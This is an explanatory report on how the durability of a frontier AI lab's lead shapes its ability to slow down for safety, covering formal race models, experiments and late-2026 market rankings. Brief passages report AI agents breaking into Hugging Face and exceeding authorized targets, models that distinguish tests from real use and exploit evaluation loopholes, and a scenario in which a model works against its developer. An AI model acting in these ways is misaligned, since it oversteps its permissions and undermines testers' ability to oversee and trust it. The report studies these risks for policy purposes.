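# How the durability of a frontier AI lab's market lead affects its safety incentives and capacity for restraint

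## What a lead and a margin let an AI lab do

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. In 2026 the best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. These companies compete for customers, investors and staff. Their safety decisions, such as how long to test a model before selling it or whether to sell it at all, can put them at a disadvantage. A lab with a secure market position may make those decisions differently from one with close rivals.

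People disagree about whether a durable lead makes a lab more or less cautious. One view is that it permits restraint. A lab that expects to stay ahead can test for a few extra months without losing its place, can pay for safety work out of profits, and has a valuable business to lose if one of its models causes a disaster. A lab with close rivals and falling prices has much less room for restraint, whatever its managers prefer.

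On the other view, a durable lead removes outside checks on a lab. Customers cannot punish carelessness by switching to a competitor. Governments come to depend on the lab because only it understands its systems. If no competitor can catch up, others cannot easily take away the lab's power.

### Moats, leads, margins and commoditization

A moat is anything that keeps rivals from taking a firm's customers or matching its product, such as a secret training method, privileged access to computer chips, or a long-term contract. A lead is the gap between the best lab and the next best, measured either in capability or in the months the follower needs to catch up.

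Moat durability is how long a firm can expect its advantage to last, including while it slows down. Suppose a lab is six months ahead only because it works quickly. If it halts for two months while its rivals keep moving at the pace it used to set, its lead shrinks to four months. A lab whose advantage is a three-year contract with a large customer loses much less of it over the same two months. So two labs with the same lead today can differ a great deal in how much they can slow down without losing it.

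Margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of serving customers. A lab that takes in $10 billion from customers and spends $6 billion serving them has a 40% margin. It may still lose money overall, because margin doesn't include the very large cost of training the next model.

Commoditization is the process by which rival models become interchangeable and compete mainly on price. It tends to happen one task at a time. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. According to the newsletter Interconnects AI, a task becomes far cheaper once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A lab can therefore lead in capability and still have nothing special to sell for much of the work its customers want done. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan,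 Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that many tasks already do not justify paying for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

### Time, cash and expected profits

A lab's "strong position" can mean at least three things: it has time before rivals catch up, it has cash available now, or it expects profits later. These often go together, since a better product usually sells better, but a lab can have one without the others.

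Alder, an invented lab, has a best model that is six months ahead of every rival's. It earns $10 billion a year and spends $16 billion, so it loses $500 million a month, and it has $3 billion in the bank. Its managers want to test the next model for four more months. Alder's lead is long enough to allow the delay, with two months to spare, but its cash is barely enough. Four months of losses would take $2 billion of the $3 billion, before counting lost sales of the new model.

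Birch, another invented lab, belongs to a company that makes $60 billion a year in profit from advertising. Its model is about as good as those of two rivals. Birch could hire every safety researcher on the market and go a year without selling any AI. But it has no lead, so if it holds back its next model for four months while its rivals carry on, it will be selling a model four months out of date.

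A lab's expected profits can change while its lead and cash stay the same. Suppose Alder's customers have built their software around its models and would need years to switch. Its lead is still six months and its bank balance still $3 billion, but its owners can now expect years of income. If they instead expect cheap copies of its models within the year, the same lead is worth little to them. Banking researchers call the present value of such future profits franchise value.

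Expected profits also work differently from the other two. A lab cannot pay salaries with them directly, but it can raise cash now by promising investors a share of them, which might solve Alder's problem. They affect what a lab wants as well as what it can do, but knowing that they are large is not enough to predict how the lab will behave. It has reason to be careful if it will keep the profits as long as it avoids disaster, and reason to rush if they will go to whoever gets there first.

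### Forms of restraint

Restraint here means any choice to go slower or release less for safety that requires a sacrifice from the lab. The table lists the main forms, roughly from the smallest sacrifice to the largest.

| Form of restraint | What the lab does | What it mainly uses up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety research | Pays staff and sets aside computing power to study and fix dangerous behavior | Cash |
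| Longer testing | Keeps a finished model off the market while testers examine it | Time, and the sales lost during the delay |
| Limited release | Sells to fewer customers, or removes or blocks some abilities | Cash from lost sales, and expected profits if customers settle with a rival |
| Slower development | Trains stronger models less quickly than it could | Time, and the expected profits that depend on staying ahead |
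| A pause | Stops work on stronger models altogether | All three: the lead shrinks, most bills continue, and rivals may take the market |

This order is typical, but it has exceptions. A one-week pause costs less than delaying a finished product by a year, and a very large research program can cost more than either.

Safety research is also the form that overlaps most with ordinary product work. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model launched in September 2026, describes a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI built the test after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that July. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond its target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Paying customers would want that improvement too, so this kind of work partly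 pays for itself, and a lab might do it even with no lead and a thin margin.

Longer testing takes time and money, and the amount needed has been rising. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers probably need more time to reach the same confidence. According to the report, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how they plan to manage risks as their models grow stronger. Most such measures remain voluntary, so it is largely up to each lab whether to fund them.

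A lab can limit a release by restricting who gets the model or what the model can do. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organizations, but it planned to open the model to its paying users within days, so it gave up little. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI measured that model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Moonshot was not the market leader at the time, so some kinds of restraint evidently do not require a lead.

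A limited release is not always a sign of restraint. Google opened two of its autumn 2026 models only to selected users, at half price. A company might do that for safety, because it is short of chips, or to build demand, and outsiders can't always tell which.

Testing and limited release affect what customers get, but research inside the lab can continue meanwhile, so a lab may fall behind in the market and still keep its research lead. Pacing means slowing development itself so that safety work can keep up, without necessarily stopping. A lab that paces alone gives up more of its research lead the longer its rivals do not slow down too.

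### The market in December 2026

At the start of December 2026 Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model, by a small margin and on most but not all tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into one score, the Intelligence Index. When it introduced the current version on October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The next day Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By November 17, three weeks after the current version was introduced, Anthropic had retaken first place with Claude Fable 5.2, and a new OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

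Fable 5.2 scores 65 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, against about 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Neon, Google's fourth model in seven weeks, came third with 61 in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). So about four points separate the three labs' best models. A single release can move a lab's score by more than twice that gap. Google's Carbon scored nine points more than Gemini 4 Argon, which the company had launched four weeks earlier.

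Google has shown this year how quickly a company with money can close a deficit. Argon, launched on September 30, was its first proprietary model above the smaller Flash class in over seven months. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), it scored 23 points more than the previous such model and put Google back among the top three labs. Google, with its advertising business, is the nearest real counterpart to Birch.

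Who leads also depends on the test. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. On the text ranking run by Arena, a site that compares models head to head, Opus 5.5 held first place for four days before Argon passed it, and Google held the top three places on November 22 (杨, 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*). Fable 5.2 was still first on Arena's separate ranking for agents. The top of the market seems to be three labs within weeks of one another, with Anthropic slightly ahead on broad measures.

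The best open-weight models are further back. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score. On December 3, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day for each day without a better open model. Because the lag is based on the leaders' past progress, Moonshot will reach today's frontier in about three months only if it improves as fast as they did.

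Other estimates of the gap range from three to ten months. The research group Epoch AI put the average at around three months in October 2025, in an analysis listed in its *Open-weight models*, and later found an average of four months for the first part of 2026. The gap is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the best open model in that field, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

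Much of the spread probably comes from the choice of test. Developers can train on public test questions, by accident or on purpose. The undated analysis *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that on October 23 the model scored 55 on the older version of the Intelligence Index, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5, at half the price per unit of text. Four days later, Artificial Analysis switched to the new version, which draws 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or answers, and the gap grew from 3 points to 12. The new version also covers different tasks, so the private questions and answers may not explain all of the change.

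How long a lab can delay a model depends on its lead over the nearest closed rival, which was a matter of weeks in late 2026. Open-weight models affect the lab's margin more, because they limit what it can charge for work that a three- or six-month-old model does well enough. All these figures cover only released models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real lead could be longer or shorter than the public rankings suggest.

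## How the size of a lead changes a leader's safety

The top labs were only weeks apart in late 2026, so it matters how much caution a lead of a given size makes possible. Much of the theory on this starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents a simple formal model of a race where developers trade safety against the chance of finishing first. In this model, the leading team's safety rises in proportion to its lead. How steeply it rises depends on how much the second team minds losing.

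### The rules of the race

In one model of an AI race, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference because those teams don't finish building their AI.

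Every team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A team gets 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's "enmity" toward the others. At e = 0, a rival's safe win is as good to the team as its own, and at e = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. Between companies, enmity could be purely financial. It would be high if the winner took the whole market, and low if the runner-up still did good business.

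The model puts capability and safety on the same scale, so it measures a lead relative to the delay that full precautions would cause. If full precautions would delay a lab by twelve months, Alder, the invented lab with a six-month lead, has a lead of 0.5. If researchers found a way to achieve the same safety with a six-month delay, Alder's lead would be 1. Reducing the delay therefore helps the leader as much as getting further ahead.

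### Why the second team sets the leader's safety

In the first case, all teams know one another's capabilities, and Δ is the gap in capability between the best team and the second best. The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, so it has to work out when the second team would try to overtake it.

Say the leader picks safety S. The second team starts Δ behind, so it can overtake only by choosing a safety level below S − Δ. Its payoff from doing that is at most S − Δ, since it wins but may cause a disaster. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the second team gets (1 − e) × S. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the game with these payoffs written out. The second team is indifferent when

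S − Δ = (1 − e) × S, which gives S = Δ / e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ / e, or 1 if Δ / e is more than 1. If it were any safer, the second team would gain by cutting corners and the leader would lose the race. Choosing less safety would add risk without any benefit.

If e = 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader tried for 0.5 instead, the second team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.3 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth nothing. When the leader stays at 0.2, the second team would have to give up all its precautions just to catch up, and a win with no precautions is worth nothing.

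| Lead | Leader's safety at e = 1 | At e = 0.5 | At e = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

Halving enmity doubles the leader's safety until safety reaches 1. At e = 1, the leader spends exactly its lead on precautions, as one would expect if a lead were simply spare time. At lower enmity, it can spend more than its lead. With e = 0.5 and a six-month lead, Alder could take the full twelve months because its nearest rival holds back too. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the second team's safety as 1 − e times the leader's, which here means a delay of six months.

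Bova and colleagues study one way to reduce enmity, a "windfall clause" in which every firm promises to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, because the winner keeps less and the losers value some of what it gives away. If firms pledge half the prize and value the donations as highly as their own profits, enmity halves. If they consider a donation 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity falls by three-eighths. These reductions depend on the winner keeping its promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such a large windfall might be powerful enough to break it.

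### How likely a disaster is on average

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, so the size of the lead varies. When µ is high, skill matters much more than corner-cutting, so leads tend to be large compared with the advantage a team gives up by being safe.

With n teams, the average gap between the best and the second best is µ / (n + 1). As long as µ is no larger than e, no lead is big enough to hit the cap on safety, and the average chance of disaster is

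1 − µ / (e × (n + 1)).

At µ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives 2/3 for two teams and 5/6 for five. When µ is larger than e, some leads are bigger than the leader needs for full safety, and the surplus doesn't reduce risk any further. The formula then has an added term to account for the surplus, (µ − e)^(n+1) / (e × (n + 1) × µ^n).

In this model, extra teams reduce safety only by making a close second more likely. If Alder is six months ahead of its nearest rival, its safety is the same whether it has one rival or ten. In later models, the number of rivals has other effects. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites one in which splitting up the industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

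The two-in-three chance of disaster comes from the chosen values, not from data about AI, so the size of the effect deserves less trust than its direction. Setting e = 1 is extreme for companies, which would surely rather see a competitor succeed than suffer a catastrophe. At e = 0.25, with µ still 1, the risk for two teams falls to 23%. When Armstrong and colleagues published the model in a journal in 2016, they said its practical lessons would apply only if the results held up in more realistic models.

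### Why knowing the others' positions can raise the risk

The results so far are for teams that know every team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know no team's capability, not even their own. The table gives the average chance of disaster with two teams.

| What the teams know | µ = 1, e = 1 | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 |
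| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No capabilities at all | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Teams are always safest when they know nothing. Each then has one chance in n of winning, and lowering its safety improves that only a little. Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, both at safety 0.5. If one lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.5, so the gain is 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 less safe, a loss of 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level. In general, the equilibrium safety level is s = µ / (e × n), capped at 1.

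When teams know their own capability, safety becomes c / (e × n − e + 1), again capped at 1, so a team with low capability takes few precautions. Such a team wins only if every other team is weaker. This makes extra teams less harmful, and if µ is high enough, they reduce the risk. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, I calculate a risk of 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races instead. Two strong teams that learn they are level will both drop nearly all their precautions, though either would have been careful if it had known only its own strength. Lopsided races are safe, but a leader's safety cannot exceed 1, so they cannot make up for the close ones. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on how often each kind of danger arises, which is why the order changes between the last two columns of the table.

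Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, so that the best score does not always win. Public knowledge of the rivals' positions is then more dangerous than secrecy only when even a small lead is very likely to decide the winner. They use the space race as an example. American planners had underestimated the Soviet satellite program, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States launched its own satellite within four months. Learning a rival's position clearly sped up the American program. The example is weaker evidence about safety, because a failed satellite launch could hardly have been a disaster for both countries.

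AI labs in late 2026 fall between the public and private cases. Public rankings show the top three labs' released models nearly level, which is close to the worst position in the theoretical model. But the labs keep their unreleased models private, so none can be sure of its true lead.

### What the model leaves out

This model has one prize, and the race ends when a team wins it. Real labs sell one model after another, and a lab that loses first place can win it back within weeks, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026. Losing one round matters much less than losing the only round, which should mean lower enmity and more safety. However, a follower that later finishes its own AI can still cause the disaster that the leader avoided. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that the loser's precautions count too. Both teams then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the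 benefit of its own care. If both teams' precautions count equally, enmity is 1, and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, safety can fall by half.

Teams also choose their level of safety only once, so they cannot slow down, see whether the others follow, and speed up again if they don't. Models that run over time can allow for this, but their results are less clear-cut. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), for example, whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one depends on enmity and the laggard's capability.

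The model assumes that the only drawback of safety is that it slows a lab down. It leaves out cash, which Alder would run short of during a long delay. It also leaves out precautions that customers would pay for, such as OpenAI's work to keep its models within their authorized targets, which might barely slow a lab down. The model treats every step toward full safety as slowing a lab by the same amount, though in practice the first precautions probably slow it less than the last.

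The model also assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to a rival when e = 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that limit. It models two states that can either pause, which is perfectly safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. Luck plays some part in who wins. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which luck plays only a small part, and shows how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with how good a safe win is, before each state prefers to pause.

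| State and situation | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either state, equal capability | 1.6 times | 8.9 times |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning on equal terms | Always pauses | 1.4 times |
| The laggard in that race | 3.6 times | 16.4 times |

A lead makes the leader much more willing to pause, even alone, and the laggard more willing to race. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader's chance of winning then drops from 88% to 62%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% if both had raced to about 6%. The leader's restraint therefore reduces the risk even without the laggard's cooperation, but leaves the leader with a real chance of losing. Roussel and colleagues keep the assumptions of a single choice and a single winner, and list both among the limits of their model.

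Durability is the largest omission for the question of moats. Δ is the size of a lead at one moment, so two labs with equal leads would behave identically, even if one is ahead only because it works fast and the other has years of contracts behind it. In some models, including the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a lead can grow and shrink as firms change speed.

Still, the formula suggests that a durable advantage makes the leader safer if it already holds that advantage, but less safe if labs are still competing for it, though Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss this. A lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4 give a safety of 0.5. If customers get locked in to whichever lab wins the next round, losing becomes worse, so enmity might rise to 0.8, which would reduce the leader's safety to 0.25. If the lock-in instead protects today's leader, so that its lead is in effect 0.4, and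 enmity is unchanged, the leader could maintain full safety.

### How people behave when they are ahead

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants recruited online and had each person play a company in an AI race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, while a single round paid at most 2.4 units.

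Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback from choosing Unsafe, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

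The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected more safe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. A player's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play either. The 10% group, which they added later, chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time.

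They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players imitated their opponents. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 80% higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Being ahead seemed to make players more careful, as each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an Unsafe choice (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048).

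That result is fragile. It is not statistically significant when the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice (−0.238, p = 0.113). It also applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimate changes sign, and leaders become slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In the simpler regressions, which average over the previous round's choices, the coefficient for being ahead is slightly positive and not significant at the 5% level. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than these estimates support.

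Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points on average. This follows from the rules, because players can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe. A one-step lead means that a player has chosen Unsafe two more times than the opponent. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader is ahead because it is more capable, but no player in the experiment had a capability advantage. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a disaster in the model hurts everyone. A better test of whether a lead makes people careful would assign head starts at random and make all players share the losses.

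*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the game with language models as the players. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices among the seven models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The models had no common response to being ahead. The size of the gap was the best predictor of GPT-5-nano's next choice but did not help predict Claude Opus 5's.

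In races among three to five copies of GPT-5-nano, leaders chose Unsafe 19.7% of the time and the player in last place 33.1%, which fits the idea that falling behind leads to risk-taking. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, leaders chose Unsafe more often than the player in last place, 63.2% to 50.2%. Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem as in the human experiment, that the players who take the most risks become the leaders. It is also unclear how well such models follow the race. In a separate check, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

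## When a leader can afford to pause

A lab can pause work on stronger models for up to the length of its lead and still be first when it resumes. During the pause it can test its existing models, study how they fail, and move researchers and computing power to safety work. Alder, with its six-month lead, could pause for all six months, and each of the three top labs of late 2026 could pause for a few weeks. These figures assume that rivals advance no faster than the leader did before the pause, and they don't show whether the leader would want to pause.

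### Plans that depend on a lead

In *AI 2027*, a fictional account of how superhuman AI might arrive, the leading company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of the others. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain learns that its best model is working against it. It shuts the model down and goes back to a weaker one that people can monitor, although a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown, then regains it with computing power that the US government makes OpenBrain's American rivals sell.

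The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes a closer race, with two American companies one month behind OpenBrain. All three put capabilities above everything else, because any company that slowed down would lose to the other two.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, treats a company's lead as one of several sources of time for safety work. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. These are one researcher's guesses, and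 the plans also differ in political will, so the drop from 75% to 7% can't be attributed to extra time alone.

Plan C depends on the leading company being willing to use its lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that this company is responsible and that its managers would accept very large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months.

A country could also use its lead to pause, possibly for longer than the lead itself. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted. A halt would slow China too, because much of its progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and from algorithms that Americans discovered.

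Theft can erase a leader's advantage. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from able to protect their models against a determined state, so a leader that races may have its best model stolen soon after finishing it. A country that slowed capabilities work while hurrying to improve security might end up further ahead than if it had raced.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. This is most plausible when the company's lead is short, because rivals would soon build whatever it held back.

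A lab can use each month of its lead only once, so timing matters. The AI Futures Project prefers a late slowdown, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable models can help with safety research. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, which sets out a strategy for an imaginary developer called Magma, goes further by recommending aggressive scaling until AI substantially speeds up AI software research, for example more than threefold. It treats a long coordinated pause as one option after that. Both approaches require the lab to still have lead time when the dangerous period begins. The AI Futures Project also warns that a late pause might never happen, since a government could change its mind, or people might not agree that AI had reached the danger point until it was well past it.

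### How much safety a month buys

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that slower development could allow a year or two for safety research and testing. The protection this would give depends on how productive the research is, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models how safety research reduces risk. In the model, research adds to a stock of knowledge that also protects later AI models, and each fixed increase in that stock halves the monthly chance of catastrophe at a given level of AI capability and pace of development. With figures fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, one halving takes 2.9 months if a lab puts all its computing power into safety research.

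At that rate, six months would cut the danger by about 75%, and twelve months by about 94%. If the research were only a third as productive, six months would cut it by 38%. So two labs with equal leads could reduce the danger by very different amounts, and neither would know in advance how productive its research would be.

Gan also finds that a pause need not slow later development, because chips keep arriving in the meantime. If its computing power doubles every six months, a lab that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. In Gan's scenario, going at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Delaying by at most twelve months to learn first, then following the original schedule, reduces the risk to 8%, even if research is only just productive enough to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling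 of roughly 1%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

In Gan's analysis, a pause temporarily stops the hazard of training a stronger model, but the hazard of having the current models in use continues. Gan also treats the rival as a fixed deadline, so the results concern what a lead could make possible, not whether a profit-seeking lab would use its lead that way.

### Racing on or letting the follower catch up

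In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down. In their model, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) at every moment. One unit of time at full speed adds one unit of capability. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

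There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, or rate at which disasters arrive, never falls as the distance above the threshold grows, and it may rise. Until a disaster, each firm earns profit at the rate

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's progress, with α larger than β. Development has no direct cost, and firms discount future profits at rate r.

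A leader exactly on the threshold can keep racing, which preserves its lead but takes it into danger, or it can pace, advancing at speed g to stay safe while the follower races and catches up. A leader already above the threshold has to stop completely if it wants safety research to catch up as fast as possible.

Racing instead of pacing raises a firm's speed by 1 − g. If the rival races either way, this makes the firm's profit grow faster by (1 − g) × α. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's extra speed also slows the other's profit growth, so the gain is only (1 − g) × (α − β). These two gains are the cutoffs that determine how the firms behave. When α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 1.0 and 0.5, respectively.

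| Hazard of racing | What the firms do in equilibrium, when neither gains by changing its own plan |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Both race. Lasting restraint is impossible, because either firm would earn more by racing. |
| From 0.5 to 1.0 | Either both race or both pace. Both earn more if they pace, but a firm that slows down alone against a rival that always races earns less. |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing is stable and constant racing is not. A leader on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. |

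In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard rises steadily with distance from the threshold. They convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising hazard. The effective hazard is 0.9, which is between the cutoffs.

The leader starts on the threshold with the follower 0.1 behind. If the leader goes at half speed while the follower races, the gap closes in 0.2 units of time. Racing from the start is worth 0.3448 times the leader's initial rate of profit. Slowing down until the follower catches up, and then racing because the follower is still racing, is worth 0.3396 times that rate, so the leader races from the start. If both firms would pace after the catch-up, slowing down is worth 0.3699 times that rate by the same formulas, so the leader slows down.

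The gap and the hazard are the same in both cases, so the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do once they are level. With these numbers, a 17% chance of cooperation would be enough to make slowing down worthwhile if the leader could go back to racing as soon as the follower refused to pace.

Using only part of the lead to slow down doesn't solve the problem. Below the upper cutoff, a leader whose rival always races loses more growth from a short slowdown than it saves in risk. But these firms count only their own lost profits as the harm from a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they also cared about the losses to society. The responsible leader in Greenblatt's Plan C does care about those losses.

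The threshold also rises at the same speed whether or not a firm pauses, so a lab in this model can't use a pause to speed up safety research, which is the purpose of Plan C. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which favors pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to just over 0.55 would bring the upper cutoff below 0.9, and a leader on the threshold would slow down even with no hope of cooperation.

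### Why a wider gap can discourage a pause

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's choice depends on how far it is above the safety threshold and how far it is ahead of the other firm. A leader that is close to the threshold and only slightly ahead pauses, and both distances shrink. Some leaders race a little further before pausing. A leader far above the threshold races forever, because safety research would take too long to catch up and existing AI models would stay dangerous in the meantime.

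A wider lead can make a pausing leader race, but it never makes a racing leader pause. The table applies the paper's formulas to a leader at the threshold, for leads of different sizes, assuming that both firms pace once the follower catches up.

| Gap | Time until the follower catches up | Value of slowing down at once | Value of racing forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
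| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.344 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.337 | 0.345 |

At this level of hazard, the leader slows down only to reach the joint pacing that follows, and a wider gap means a longer wait for it. Once the gap reaches about 0.29, racing forever is better for the leader than slowing down. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, slowing down is worthwhile even without joint pacing, so a leader at the threshold slows down however far ahead it is.

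This is the reverse of the one-shot race, where a lead was useful only for winning and a bigger lead made the leader safer. Here a lead earns money for as long as it lasts, and pausing gives up the lead. A longer lead therefore gives a lab more time to pause but, at intermediate hazards, can weaken its financial reason to pause. The extra time probably matters more if the lab's managers care a great deal about avoiding disaster for its own sake, but a lab that follows its profits may well keep racing.

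### Customers who stay through a pause

These firms have no moat apart from capability. Each unit of time that the leader fully pauses brings the follower one unit closer. Real labs would keep some customers even without a lead in capability. Fudenberg and Koh do not study this, but their formulas suggest how it would change the leader's choice.

If customers stay even when the leader doesn't have the newest model, the leader's profits depend less on its own progress, so α falls. If the follower always races, a leader on the threshold slows down when the hazard is above (1 − g) × α. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and g = 1/2, α would only have to fall from 2 to just under 1.8 for the leader to slow down alone, so a moderately loyal customer base could be enough.

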